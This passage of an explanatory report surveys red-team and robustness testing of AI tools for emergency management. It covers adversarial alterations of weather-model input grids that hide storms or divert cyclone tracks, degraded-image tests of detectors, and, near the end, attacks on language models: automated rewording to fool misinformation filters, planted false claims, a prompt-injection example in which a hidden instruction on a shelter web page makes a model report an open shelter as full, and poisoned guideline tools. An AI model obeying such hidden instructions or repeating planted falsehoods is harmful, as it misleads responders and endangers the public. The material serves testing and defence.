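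Three chosen cases show that concealment can work, but not how often it does. GenCast's developers trained it on weather from 1979 to 2018, which includes Katrina and the heat wave, so its original forecasts of those two events may be better than its forecasts of a new event would be.

### Limits on region and variable in FourCastNet

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) used different limits to keep an attack from being noticed. They attacked FourCastNet, a 2022 model with a finer grid of 721 by 1,440 points but only 20 variables. They tried to make the 24-hour forecast resemble the weather 120 hours ahead, so that conditions would seem to arrive four days early. With no limits on the attack, the altered forecast was closer to this target than to the true weather at 24 hours.

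They then restricted the attack to changing only the temperature near the ground, and in one experiment only within a rectangle over South America. Penalties discouraged abrupt jumps between neighbouring points and values outside a normal range. The global temperature-only attack produced results much like those of the unrestricted attack. The regional attack changed the forecast in the rectangle and left other regions unchanged, but it did not reproduce the target's temperature pattern. Arif and colleagues suspect that the model diluted the change by mixing information from neighbouring areas.

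Without the smoothness penalty, the alteration showed up as an obvious patch on the map. The restriction to one variable is less clearly an advantage to the attacker. Arif and colleagues treat it as stealthy because fewer fields look wrong, but a real change in temperature usually comes with changes in pressure and wind, so altering temperature alone could give the attack away.

They also report that the alterations were smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The temperature-only alteration had about 57% of the noise's overall size, and the regional one about 10%. These totals are misleading because the noise covered all 20 variables and the attack changed only one. Averaged over only the values that the attack could change, the temperature-only alteration was about two and a half times as large as the noise, and the regional one about twice as large. If the noise used the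 customary scale, on which each variable's standard deviation equals one, the temperature-only alteration was typically well over ten degrees, which a forecaster looking at the starting map would probably notice.

Arif and colleagues present maps of individual cases but give no success rate over many dates. They show that an attacker can steer a forecast by changing a single variable, and the GenCast study shows that very small changes can be enough. Neither study demonstrates an attack that is both very small and limited to one variable in one region.

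### Could someone do this to a live forecast?

Both teams assumed that the attacker has white-box access, which includes the model's parameters. Imgrund and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers have published most leading AI weather models, and Mahendran and colleagues agree that it is realistic. Without the parameters, an attacker would have to learn by trial and error from a system that produces one forecast per time step. At 12 hours a step, 1,000 trials would take 500 days, and such attacks usually need more trials than that. An attacker could instead collect published forecasts and train an imitation of the model, but this would also be slow. Keeping a model's parameters private would make an attack much harder.

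The teams also altered the finished grid, whereas an intruder would more likely control an instrument that feeds it. Quality checks can reject that instrument's readings, and data assimilation dilutes any that get through. Imgrund and colleagues say they allowed for this by choosing a low noise limit. That limits the size of the alteration, but the attack also depends on a precise pattern across many variables and heights. The assimilation system combines a satellite's radiation readings with its other data, and neither team showed that false readings could produce the required pattern. An intruder inside a weather centre who could edit the grid file directly would not face this obstacle.

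The obstacle may also shrink as AI takes over more of the forecasting process. ECMWF is experimenting with a model that forecasts directly from observations, without first assimilating them into a grid. Imgrund and colleagues expect that such models would let an attacker calculate how each reading affects the forecast.

Timing also makes an attack difficult, because the attacker has to prepare the alteration before the genuine grid exists, working from an earlier forecast of it. Weather services also update their forecasts several times a day. If someone altered one grid to hide a hurricane, the next grid could show it again, and a storm that vanished and reappeared would make forecasters suspicious. The attacker would have to keep altering grids until officials had made their decisions.

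Imgrund and colleagues accept that this makes the attack more complex, but suggest that it could also help the attacker. The background carries earlier false data into each new grid, so smaller alterations might build up over several days. They did not test this idea, and genuine observations would keep correcting the grid over that time.

A 2014 cyberattack on the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) temporarily disrupted its satellite feeds. More recently, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025), French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather. The NOAA attack shows that intruders can gain access, and the Paris case points to a possible motive, but neither involved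 the calculated alteration of data that the laboratory attacks require. Mahendran and colleagues expect a real attack to take substantial expertise and sustained effort, and Imgrund and colleagues consider it more suitable for a state than for an ordinary criminal.

### Later attacks on rain and storm tracks

Ueyama and colleagues provide the broadest check on the GenCast result. They were studying how small interventions in the atmosphere might one day reduce dangerous rainfall, and used the earlier attack for comparison. They tested all 219 extreme rain events over land in 2022 that met their threshold and that GenCast had forecast correctly. In each case, they changed only the temperature and wind values in the grid 12 hours before the rain.

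The attack removed 95% of the rain that GenCast forecast for the target areas. To see whether the effect depended on GenCast, Ueyama and colleagues fed the same alterations into GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model with a different design. GraphCast's forecast rain in those areas fell by 48%. An attacker who lacks a model's parameters might therefore still do damage by preparing the alterations on a similar model, but would have much less control over the result.

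The attack also left signs that a meteorologist might recognise. In several cases the rain vanished with no increase nearby, although less rain in one place would normally mean more in another. The largest changes to temperature and wind were high in the atmosphere, where they have limited influence on this kind of rain. The pattern of extreme rain elsewhere in the world also changed, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 means no change.

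Ueyama and colleagues' own method steers GenCast as it produces a forecast, which keeps the altered weather closer to the patterns the model has learned as normal. At its strongest setting, the method removed 85% of the rain in GenCast's forecast and 56% in GraphCast's, and it scored 0.96 on the same scale. They present this as a step towards weather control, but the results also matter for security because the more natural alterations were smaller, disturbed the rest of the forecast less and carried over better to a second model, which would all help an attacker.

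They did not try either method on a physics-based model. Such a model needs a starting grid in which wind, pressure and temperature balance one another, and alterations that upset this balance may die away quickly. If they do, a physics-based forecast from the same corrupted grid would still show the rain, and forecasters could tell from its disagreement with the AI forecast that something was wrong.

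Deng and colleagues attacked forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks. Specialised software finds a cyclone in a forecast by looking for features such as low pressure around a warm core, then joins the positions into a track. The researchers altered GraphCast's output before it reached this software, to make the software produce a track they had chosen. In one example, they diverted the forecast track of Hurricane Maria towards a region with many oil refineries. Their method matched the chosen tracks more often than earlier attacks did and created fewer false storms elsewhere. The attacker needs access to the forecast files but not to any weather instrument. The researchers also used the altered forecasts to guide a search for inputs that would lead to the same track.

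In the conference abstract *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) tested standard attacks on Operational GraphCast at quarter-degree resolution. The attacks controlled cyclone tracks effectively, but they blurred the storms and made temperature and wind change unrealistically from place to place within them. The same happened with a version that other researchers had retrained to show fine detail better. An emergency manager who sees only a storm's track on a map would not notice the blurring, but a forecaster who examined the underlying fields might.

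### The models that hurricane forecasters use now

No published study appears to have tested an attack on the Google DeepMind model that the US National Hurricane Center uses. The model is newer than any in these experiments. The company introduced it in June 2025 as a specialised cyclone model that generates 50 possible scenarios for each storm, having trained it on gridded weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones.

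Like the models tested earlier, the newer model learned from gridded weather data and depends on an accurate picture of the current atmosphere, so carefully chosen errors would very likely affect it. It is much less certain how well an alteration prepared on another model would work. When Ueyama and colleagues transferred the original attack from GenCast to GraphCast, it reduced the forecast rain in their examples from India and Brazil but largely failed in the one from Japan, where a typhoon caused the rain. They note that AI models differ in how they forecast typhoons even without interference.

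The GraphCast experiments may apply more directly to another American system. In December 2025 NOAA, the Center's parent agency, began operating an AI global model that it built by retraining GraphCast on its own data. The two models are closely related, but retraining changes the parameters, so an attack on the public version might not work on NOAA's.

The Center's forecasters weigh tracks from several AI and physics-based models, so if an attacker altered the output of only one, its track would visibly differ from the others. Corrupted observations could be more serious because they can reach many models at once. It is still unknown whether those models would then agree on the same false track. NOAA and Google DeepMind could test this by running the models now in use, including the physics-based ones, on altered grids from past hurricanes.

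## Laboratory tests with missing, noisy and misaligned data

Laboratory tests of degraded data imitate ordinary faults, whereas the attacks on weather models used errors that a computer had chosen for their effect. Testers damage good data by a known amount and measure how much worse the system performs. They don't need access to the model's parameters, so an emergency service can run many of these tests on a product it bought rather than built.

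### Finding the point where a system stops being useful

The tester picks one fault, applies it at increasing strength, and plots the system's score at each level. The system stops being useful where its score falls below the acceptable minimum. The emergency service has to set that minimum, because the tester cannot decide how many missed casualties are tolerable.

*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applied 19 faults at five strengths to aerial photographs. Eleven detection models kept between 52% and 60% of their normal accuracy on average. *REOBench* (2025) used much the same method, with 12 faults, on larger models that interpret satellite and aerial images. Averages like these are of little help to a search team because accuracy can depend heavily on the type of fault. In the 2023 tests, it was over 40 percentage points higher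 under altered brightness than under one type of blur.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that look for people in drone images and reported the results for each image condition separately. It simulated nine conditions, including smoke, dust, flood water, rain and low light, at three strengths each. The detectors ran on two collections of search-and-rescue images, using a single consumer graphics card. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, because a crew in the air could not keep resetting it to suit the weather.

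Rain produced a gradual decline in the collection of pictures taken from lower altitude. The detector YOLOv11 found 89% of the people in clear images and still found 86% in the heaviest simulated rain. Low light produced a collapse in the same collection:

| Detector | People found in normal light | With 33% of the light | With 13% of the light | With 4.5% of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 88% | 42% | 8% | 0% |
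| RT-DETR | 89% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| YOLOv11 | 89% | 18% | Under 1% | 0% |

The darkest setting is like a dim dusk, not night. In the dataset shot from a higher altitude, RT-DETR detected no people even at the mildest setting. These zeros are probably not due to a badly chosen threshold, because a score that covers all thresholds also fell almost to zero.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran YOLOv11 on 300 real drone images taken at dusk or night, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. Those images show lit city streets instead of countryside, and the researchers had no daytime pictures of the same scenes, so darkness may explain only part of the failure. After they retrained the detector on milder simulated darkness, it found 19% of the people at the darkest simulated setting but only 4 of the 759 in the real images. Good results in simulated darkness are therefore weak evidence that a detector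 will find people in real images taken at night.

A curve measured with one camera may not hold for another. The heaviest rain hardly affected detection in the lower-altitude pictures, but in the higher-altitude ones the detectors found at most 6% of people. This may be partly because the simulation scaled rain streaks and blur to the size of the whole picture. The strongest blur was 100 pixels long in one collection and 16 in the other, although most people in both were a similar size in pixels. An agency should test with the image size and flying height it will use.

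A simple measure of image quality also cannot replace the test. The heaviest smoke and the heaviest dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, but YOLOv11 found 39% of people through the smoke and 6% through the dust.

### Errors that give no sign

A wrong output does less harm if something about it makes the operator suspicious, but the drone detectors mostly failed without any such sign. When they still found a person in a damaged image, they usually drew the box in the right place, so there were few misplaced boxes to warn the operator that they were missing other people. A frame with no boxes looks the same whether the hillside is empty or the detector has missed everyone on it.

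Sun glare on water caused errors that were easier to notice. False alarms from Faster R-CNN rose from 33 to 655 in the lower-altitude pictures. An operator would soon realise something was wrong, though checking the alarms would take time away from the search.

*Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery via CBAM-Augmented EfficientNet* (2026) describes a classifier that consistently mistook thick cloud for heavy smoke, because the two look alike at the wavelengths it used. On an overcast day, it would issue false smoke alerts that looked the same as correct ones.

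### Random noise in a hurricane forecast

In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) tested a newer version of the weather model that Arif and colleagues had attacked. They took the starting grid for 13 September 2018, the day before Florence reached North Carolina, and added random noise separately to every value of its 73 variables. They then ran the model forward 84 hours from each noisy grid.

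The researchers tested six noise levels, from 2% to 50% of each variable's standard deviation, with 30 runs at each. They took the point of lowest sea-level pressure as the storm's centre and measured its average distance from the real centre.

The track error stayed low and stable up to 10% noise and grew from 20% upwards. Even at 50%, the forecast storm moved in roughly the right direction. The model made the storm too weak and too short-lived at every noise level, including zero, so noise did not cause these errors. Officials relying on this forecast might have warned the right stretch of coast, but told people to expect a weaker storm than the one that arrived.

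Noise of this kind is an easy test because each grid point receives its own random error. A reading that is too high often sits beside one that is too low, and the model can average them out. Real faults often push many readings in the same direction, as when a badly calibrated satellite reports temperatures that are too warm everywhere it passes. When Lizerbram and colleagues added noise with a consistent bias, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. They suspect that the bias upset the model's input scaling.

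Even the smallest bias tested was 2% of a variable's mean. Sea-level pressure averages about 1,013 hectopascals, so this bias would shift it by about 20 hectopascals across the whole globe, which any weather centre would notice. The test does not show how the model would handle a bias too small to notice.

### Smooth forecasts from nonsense

In a second experiment, Lizerbram and colleagues replaced all the starting weather data with random numbers, scaled to resemble each variable's usual range. These grids contained no storms, fronts or other weather. Within 84 hours the model had still produced smooth, coherent maps of sea-level pressure, so a plausible forecast is not evidence that its input data was sound.

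Anyone who looked beyond the pressure map could see the problem in two other variables. Surface pressure kept much of its original randomness, and the relative humidity maps contained negative values, which are physically impossible.

Other models respond differently to noise. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) gave several models starting grids with noise as large as each variable's standard deviation, twice the highest level in the Florence test. Aurora and SFNO, the design behind FourCastNetv2, turned the noisy grids into realistic weather. Aurora also produced realistic weather when the researchers replaced its starting data with a picture of a cat. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into physically unrealistic patterns. The noise severely disrupted forecasts from GraphCast and from AIFS, ECMWF's AI model.

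Aurora's behaviour is helpful when the noise is mild, because the forecast recovers. GraphCast's behaviour is safer when the input is worthless, because users can see that the forecast is broken. A red team should therefore include some runs with worthless input and check whether anything in the system raises an alarm.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong date, which a clerical error could introduce. They gave Aurora and AIFS the weather for 1 January stamped 1 June. Within days, both forecasts drifted from the January weather towards conditions normal for June. An emergency office that checked only whether the temperatures suited the forecast's date would have found nothing wrong.

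*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why AI weather models tolerate tiny random errors so well. In a physics-based model, a tiny disturbance grows very quickly at small scales and then spreads to larger ones, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. Most AI models lack this rapid growth, which the paper attributes to training data that leaves out small, fast motions of the air.

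One comparison tested versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps showed no butterfly effect and made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed something close to the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Tolerance of tiny random errors thus seems to come with the features that make these models accurate. The models are still sensitive to their starting data, since larger disturbances grow in them much as they do in physics-based models.

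### Before-and-after images that do not line up

Goudemant and Francesconi (2026), in *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites*, measured how image misalignment affects damage mapping. They studied software that would run on the satellite itself, where equipment for aligning images is limited. They used 4,665 image pairs from xBD, the public dataset used in the xView2 competition, in which each building has one of four grades from undamaged to destroyed.

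The researchers shifted the later image by increasing distances relative to the earlier one. They scored every shift on the same area of ground, so buildings pushed out of the frame would not distort the comparison.

Accuracy fell rapidly once the shift reached a few tens of pixels, roughly the width of a typical building. Each pixel in these images covers less than 0.8 metres, so a 30-pixel shift is less than 24 metres on the ground. Models trained on shifted images lost accuracy more slowly, but they also failed once the shift was large enough.

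Most of the loss came from grading the damage. The software marks buildings where they appear in the earlier image. The researchers had not moved that image, so the software could find most buildings from it alone. To grade the damage, it has to compare the same building in both images, and it cannot do that when the later image is shifted by the width of a building.

This error is hard to see on the finished map because the outlines still fit the buildings and only the colours that show the damage are wrong. An operator who judged the map by its outlines would trust it even when the damage grades were close to useless. A red team should therefore score how well the system finds buildings separately from how well it grades their damage.

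The experiment moved the whole image by the same distance. On hilly terrain the error can vary from street to street, and tall buildings lean in different directions depending on the satellite's angle, so real images may not produce the same curve. Goudemant and Francesconi also used images already processed on the ground, and they expect raw satellite images to bring further problems.

### Missing stations, gauges and satellites

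Several recent tests removed inputs altogether. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast-Forecast, a model that uses weather-station data alongside other observations. Withholding data from 30% of the stations made almost no difference to the model's errors, and withholding data from half increased them slightly.

The researchers removed stations at random and left every other input intact. A hurricane destroys neighboring stations together, along with the power and telephone lines they share, so a forecaster could lose every station near landfall and keep all those inland. A red team could copy this pattern by removing stations in clusters, starting with those in the storm's path.

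*C-STRIDE* (2026) describes a model that predicts flooding across a river basin from rainfall and six river gauges. Its average error was 10.63% with all six gauges and 10.67% with only the four on the main river. When the two tributary gauges dropped out together half the time, and the readings nearest in time filled the gaps, the error rose to 11.15%. In this case the model was more accurate without the tributary gauges than with intermittent readings from them. Adding noise raised the error gradually, to 12.43% at the highest noise level.

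These figures probably understate the harm from a sudden failure. The researchers trained a separate model for each arrangement, so the four-gauge model had never relied on the missing gauges. A county whose gauge fails during a flood has to keep using the model it already runs. The averages also cover the whole basin, so they can hide larger local errors. Good accuracy on the main river doesn't help people who live beside a tributary, where the results were mixed.

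*Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages* (2025) tested how an AI flood model performed when it lost its short-range weather forecasts. Accuracy fell least in American river basins with plentiful data and little human control of the flow, and most in Indian basins with sparse data and heavily regulated rivers. A vendor's test on a well-measured American river may therefore be a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

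Changes that make a model more accurate can also make it more dependent on particular instruments. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) improved a model by training it on simulated as well as real satellite observations. But the improved version lost much more accuracy than the original when the researchers withheld data from certain instruments. Retests after an upgrade should therefore include missing data, even if scores under normal conditions have risen.

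A good system would also report more uncertainty when it loses data. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a test of this for a model that reports uncertainty from the observations separately from uncertainty in the model itself. The tester withholds one stream of observations and runs the forecast again. The uncertainty from the observations should rise while the model's own stays the same. The same test would suit many emergency tools, because if a forecast loses half its data and its stated confidence doesn't change, users can't tell from that confidence that the error may have grown.

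Images can lose data as well. In 2023 tests by He and colleagues, clouds were among the milder faults. Models kept 79% to 86% of their normal accuracy because objects outside the cloud remained as easy to find as before. A model with a high average score can still miss damage in the worst-hit district if cloud covers it. Radar can fill some of these gaps. *BRIGHT* (2025), a global collection of damage images, includes a wildfire scene in which smoke hides the ground in an ordinary image but radar clearly shows the damaged buildings.

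### Whether random faults can stand in for an attacker

Random faults are much easier to test than attacks, so it would help if a model that withstood them could also withstand an attacker. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that vulnerability to random noise and vulnerability to attack share a cause. They show that if an image classifier makes even rare errors under random noise, a much smaller, carefully chosen change can also cause an error.

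Their argument is geometric. An image with n values is a point in a space of n dimensions, and adding random noise of standard deviation σ to every value moves the point a distance of about σ√n. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the images a model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side, the distance d from the clean image to the boundary is

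d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Ford and colleagues consider a small colour image with 3,072 values. When random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 is added, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away from the original. If 1% of these copies cause an error, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original, less than a twentieth of that distance. An attacker can cause an error with a much smaller change because random noise is spread over thousands of directions, nearly all of which run alongside the boundary between correct and incorrect outputs, while the attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that crosses it.

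The formula also shows why passing a random test gives little reassurance. If the model failed on one noisy copy in a million instead of one in a hundred, the nearest error would still be only 0.48 away, about twice as far as before. A tester running a few dozen trials could not reliably tell the two models apart.

Real classifiers have curved boundaries, but the errors that Ford and colleagues found by deliberate search were about as far from the clean image as the formula predicts. They also cite a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape, although it concerns the distance to an error from a typical noisy image, not from the clean one. In their experiments, training a model to resist attacks also helped it handle noise, and training it on noise made it somewhat harder to attack.

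The link is weaker for other faults. Both types of training made the classifiers worse at handling fog and low contrast. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the model trained against attacks was 55% accurate, compared with about 85% for the normally trained model. One model for reading handwritten digits resisted small, deliberately chosen changes but handled noise no better than before. A vendor that hardened its damage-mapping software against attackers could therefore make it less reliable in smoke, and would need a separate test to find out.

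The weather experiments fit the general argument, although Ford and colleagues studied only image classifiers. Arif and colleagues recount that the developers of the original FourCastNet added random noise at 30% of each variable's standard deviation, and the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the undisturbed forecast. Deliberately chosen changes steered the same model towards a false forecast. The comparison is imperfect because averaging many forecasts can hide a bad one, and the chosen changes were larger than the noise at the points they affected.

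GenCast forecasts well from archived grids that contain natural errors, but Imgrund and colleagues made it forecast extreme wind with chosen alterations only about 4% as large as those errors. If the formula for classifiers also applied to forecasts from a grid of five million values, a model that failed in 1% of noisy runs would also fail on a grid almost 1,000 times closer to the original than a typical noisy grid is. Forecasting is a different task from classification, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much random tests could miss.

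Random tests are still worth running first. If ordinary noise makes a tool fail, an attacker can make it fail too, and the red team can send it back without preparing an attack. If the tool passes, the team has to search for the changes to the input data that cause the worst failures. The most effective searches require the model's parameters, so a county that buys its software may have to ask the vendor to run the searches or to give an independent tester access to the parameters.

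## Laboratory tests of AI that reads calls, messages and reports

An attacker can shift a temperature reading by a hundredth of a degree, but altering text means replacing whole words, which a reader may notice. But anyone can write a false sentence, and a language model may repeat it or act on it. Researchers have tested such attacks mainly on medical chatbots and on software that moderates news and social media, not on systems in use at emergency services. Several of the medical tests do involve judging how urgently somebody needs help, as a call-taker must.

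### Three routes from false text to a decision

In this invented example, a county uses AI to sort public messages during a flood and to brief the duty officer.

A classifier can mislabel a reworded message. For example, it might mark a message urgent if it says water is "pouring into" a basement flat, but routine if it says water is "getting into" the flat. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by rewording a false message until a filter lets it through.

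A language model can repeat a planted false claim. For example, if a report says that a nonexistent footbridge called Miller's Crossing has collapsed, the model may include the collapse in the briefing and add that crews should take another route.

A language model can also follow instructions hidden in the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a web page about shelters can contain a hidden instruction to describe an open shelter as full, which leads the model to list that shelter as full in its briefing.

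Testers need to record whether the model accepted a false claim or followed hidden instructions, because a model that a county has trained to discount strange claims may still follow hidden instructions.

### Rewording a message until the label changes

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, automated the rewording. Their program, BeamAttack, first finds which words most affect the classifier's score, for example by hiding each word in turn and measuring how far the score moves. A language model then proposes replacements that fit the sentence, and the program can also delete the word or leave it unchanged. BeamAttack keeps the 10 to 60 most promising versions, depending on the task, and changes another word in each. Once enough versions have flipped the label, it picks the one closest in meaning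 to the original.

The researchers attacked three classifiers on five tasks. BiLSTM is an older type of small neural network, and BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019. RoBERTa had extra training on attacked texts to make it more resistant. The table gives the share of texts whose label the attack changed.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting heavily partisan news | 100% | 100% | 100% |
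| Spotting propaganda | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia extracts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spotting rumours in Twitter threads | 100% | 80% | 87% |
| Spotting false posts about COVID-19 | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The attack succeeded on 97.16% of texts overall, below the rate of over 99% given in the paper's abstract. It reached roughly 99% in nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. It did worst against BERT and RoBERTa on Twitter rumours, which are probably the closest of the five datasets to what the public posts in a disaster.

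A changed label matters only if the message keeps its meaning. Fazla and colleagues measured this with BLEURT, which scores how similar two texts are, usually between 0 and 1. Human judges also read a sample of the rewritten texts and found that only 7% kept their meaning, while 63% meant something different and 30% were nonsense. One rewrite changed a rock band that had "stopped being together" to one that had "stopped being pants". The whole sample came from the claim-checking task, and 96% of it came from attacks on RoBERTa. BeamAttack's average BLEURT score for that combination was 0.84, its highest against RoBERTa on any task.

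Much of the gap comes from the replacement words. The language model suggests words that fit the sentence, and "open" fits almost anywhere that "closed" does. If an attack changes "closed" to "open" in a message about a road, the classifier may be right to change its label. A red team that uses such a tool on an emergency filter therefore needs people to read the rewritten messages before it counts any as failures.

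The weakness very likely carries over to emergency filters, since they can use the same kinds of classifier. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023), which introduced the test framework that BeamAttack uses, gives the example of a false alarm about approaching radioactive dust. The attacker replaces "approaching" with "coming", and a fragile filter lets the post through. The paper also reports that larger models were often easier to attack, with attacks on Google's Gemma up to 27% more successful than those on BERT.

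The success rate is much less likely to carry over. BeamAttack makes many attempts on each text and reads the classifier's probabilities after each one. Someone posting to a county's flood page cannot see those probabilities and might not learn whether the filter accepted the post. The county's own red team can see the probabilities, so it can run the search on its filter and then check whether an outsider could have found the same wording by trial and error.

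### False and misleading details in triage

Chatbots misjudge urgency even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) evaluates 150 responses per model to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the 50 high-risk cases, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. A red team would need to run a baseline test like this before planting false details.

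*Multi model assurance analysis* (2025) describes a direct test of how models handle planted false claims. Researchers wrote 300 short patient cases, had physicians check them, and put one invented detail in each, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. The models accepted the detail and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A warning in the instructions reduced the average from 66% to 44%.

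In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran the group's earlier tests on GPT-5. A vendor's summary of that work, OwnYourAI's *New model, old risks*, gives an error rate of 65% without a warning and 7.67% with one. If those figures are right, GPT-5 was about as likely as its predecessors to accept false information by default, but the warning reduced its errors far more than theirs. An emergency office would still need to test the warning on true reports that sound unlikely, such as a report of a real bridge collapse.

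The apparent source of a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* says the material included social-media conversations and real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than those on social media. This suggests that an emergency office should test its AI with the same false statement as a public post and as an entry on an official status board, since an intruder with a stolen board password might do more damage than hundreds of fake accounts.

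Callers can mislead a system with an opinion as well as a false fact, as when the wife of a man with chest pain says it's only indigestion. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested this on OpenAI's health chatbot. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms.

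In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 recommendations that changed after reassurance, 30 stayed within the range physicians considered acceptable. Only 21 of all 40 changes, with and without reassurance, were towards less urgent care. Reassurance seems to have reduced the consistency of the chatbot's recommendations more than their urgency.

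True but irrelevant data had a larger effect in one case. When a patient described suicidal thoughts, the chatbot displayed a crisis-support message in all 16 responses, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results to the case. A red team should therefore add harmless extra information, such as a long medical history, to some test calls and check that the warnings still appear.

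### How the answer format changes the failure rate

In the most widely quoted result from Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses to four cases covering only two conditions, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a separate test, the chatbot underestimated none of four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

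Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the same four cases to six other models. When the models had to choose one of four letters, as in the original format, they underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses. The rate was 50% when they answered in ordinary prose, and 21% when the case was written in a patient's own style but they still had to choose a letter.

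The scoring may explain most of this difference. Every prose answer counted as a failure recommended same-day care, which the scorers had to classify as care within 24 to 48 hours. Many prose answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign appeared, but a single-message test gives the patient no chance to reply.

The format can also change the result in the opposite direction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and gave it to GPT-5.2 25 times in each format. The model recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but chose the letter for emergency care in only four of the 25 lettered answers. A dispatch centre should therefore test a triage product in the format its call-takers see, and grade the ambulance response that would follow.

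### When the vital detail comes late in the call

Callers supply facts one at a time, rather than all at once as in a written case. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, increasingly long portions of conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. At five points in each conversation, the model had to assign one of five urgency levels. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

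The researchers scored agreement with the correct levels using *quadratic weighted kappa*:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The measure squares the size of each error, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing neighbouring levels.

With the complete hospital record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations and did not improve significantly as the conversations went on. The researchers then let the models decide when they had enough information to answer. On a sample of 50 generated conversations, the best model scored 0.295. Three expert clinicians waited longer before deciding and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Their high scores may mean that the generated conversations were clearer than real ones, but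 that would have helped the models too.

Srirag and colleagues removed or moved parts of the conversation to find out which ones mattered. Deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. Deleting the first four turns, in which patients say why they have come, changed the models' scores by 0.02 to 0.21. When the researchers moved those turns to the end, the scores returned to normal once the models reached them. The models therefore gave most weight to the main complaint wherever it appeared, and little to the vital signs and history around it.

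The models could list warning signs from the later exchanges when asked, so their difficulty was in using the information. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, the typical probability assigned to the correct level fell by a factor of two to six as the conversation went on. Turning on step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

These conversations took place in a hospital, where a nurse can measure blood pressure. A dispatcher has less information, but the test still transfers easily to emergency calls. A red team can cut off the first ten seconds of a call, as a bad line might, or have a caller report a fall and mention only at the end that the patient has stopped breathing. The safe response to that news is to raise the call's priority at once.

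A model's stated confidence is unlikely to reveal that it has underestimated an emergency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency.

### Forged guidance and hidden instructions

Some systems look up official guidance before they answer, so an attacker may try to alter the guidance. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 models 500 emergency and inpatient cases. For each case, the model chose between a genuine extract from a medical guideline and a copy with one harmful or misleading change. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

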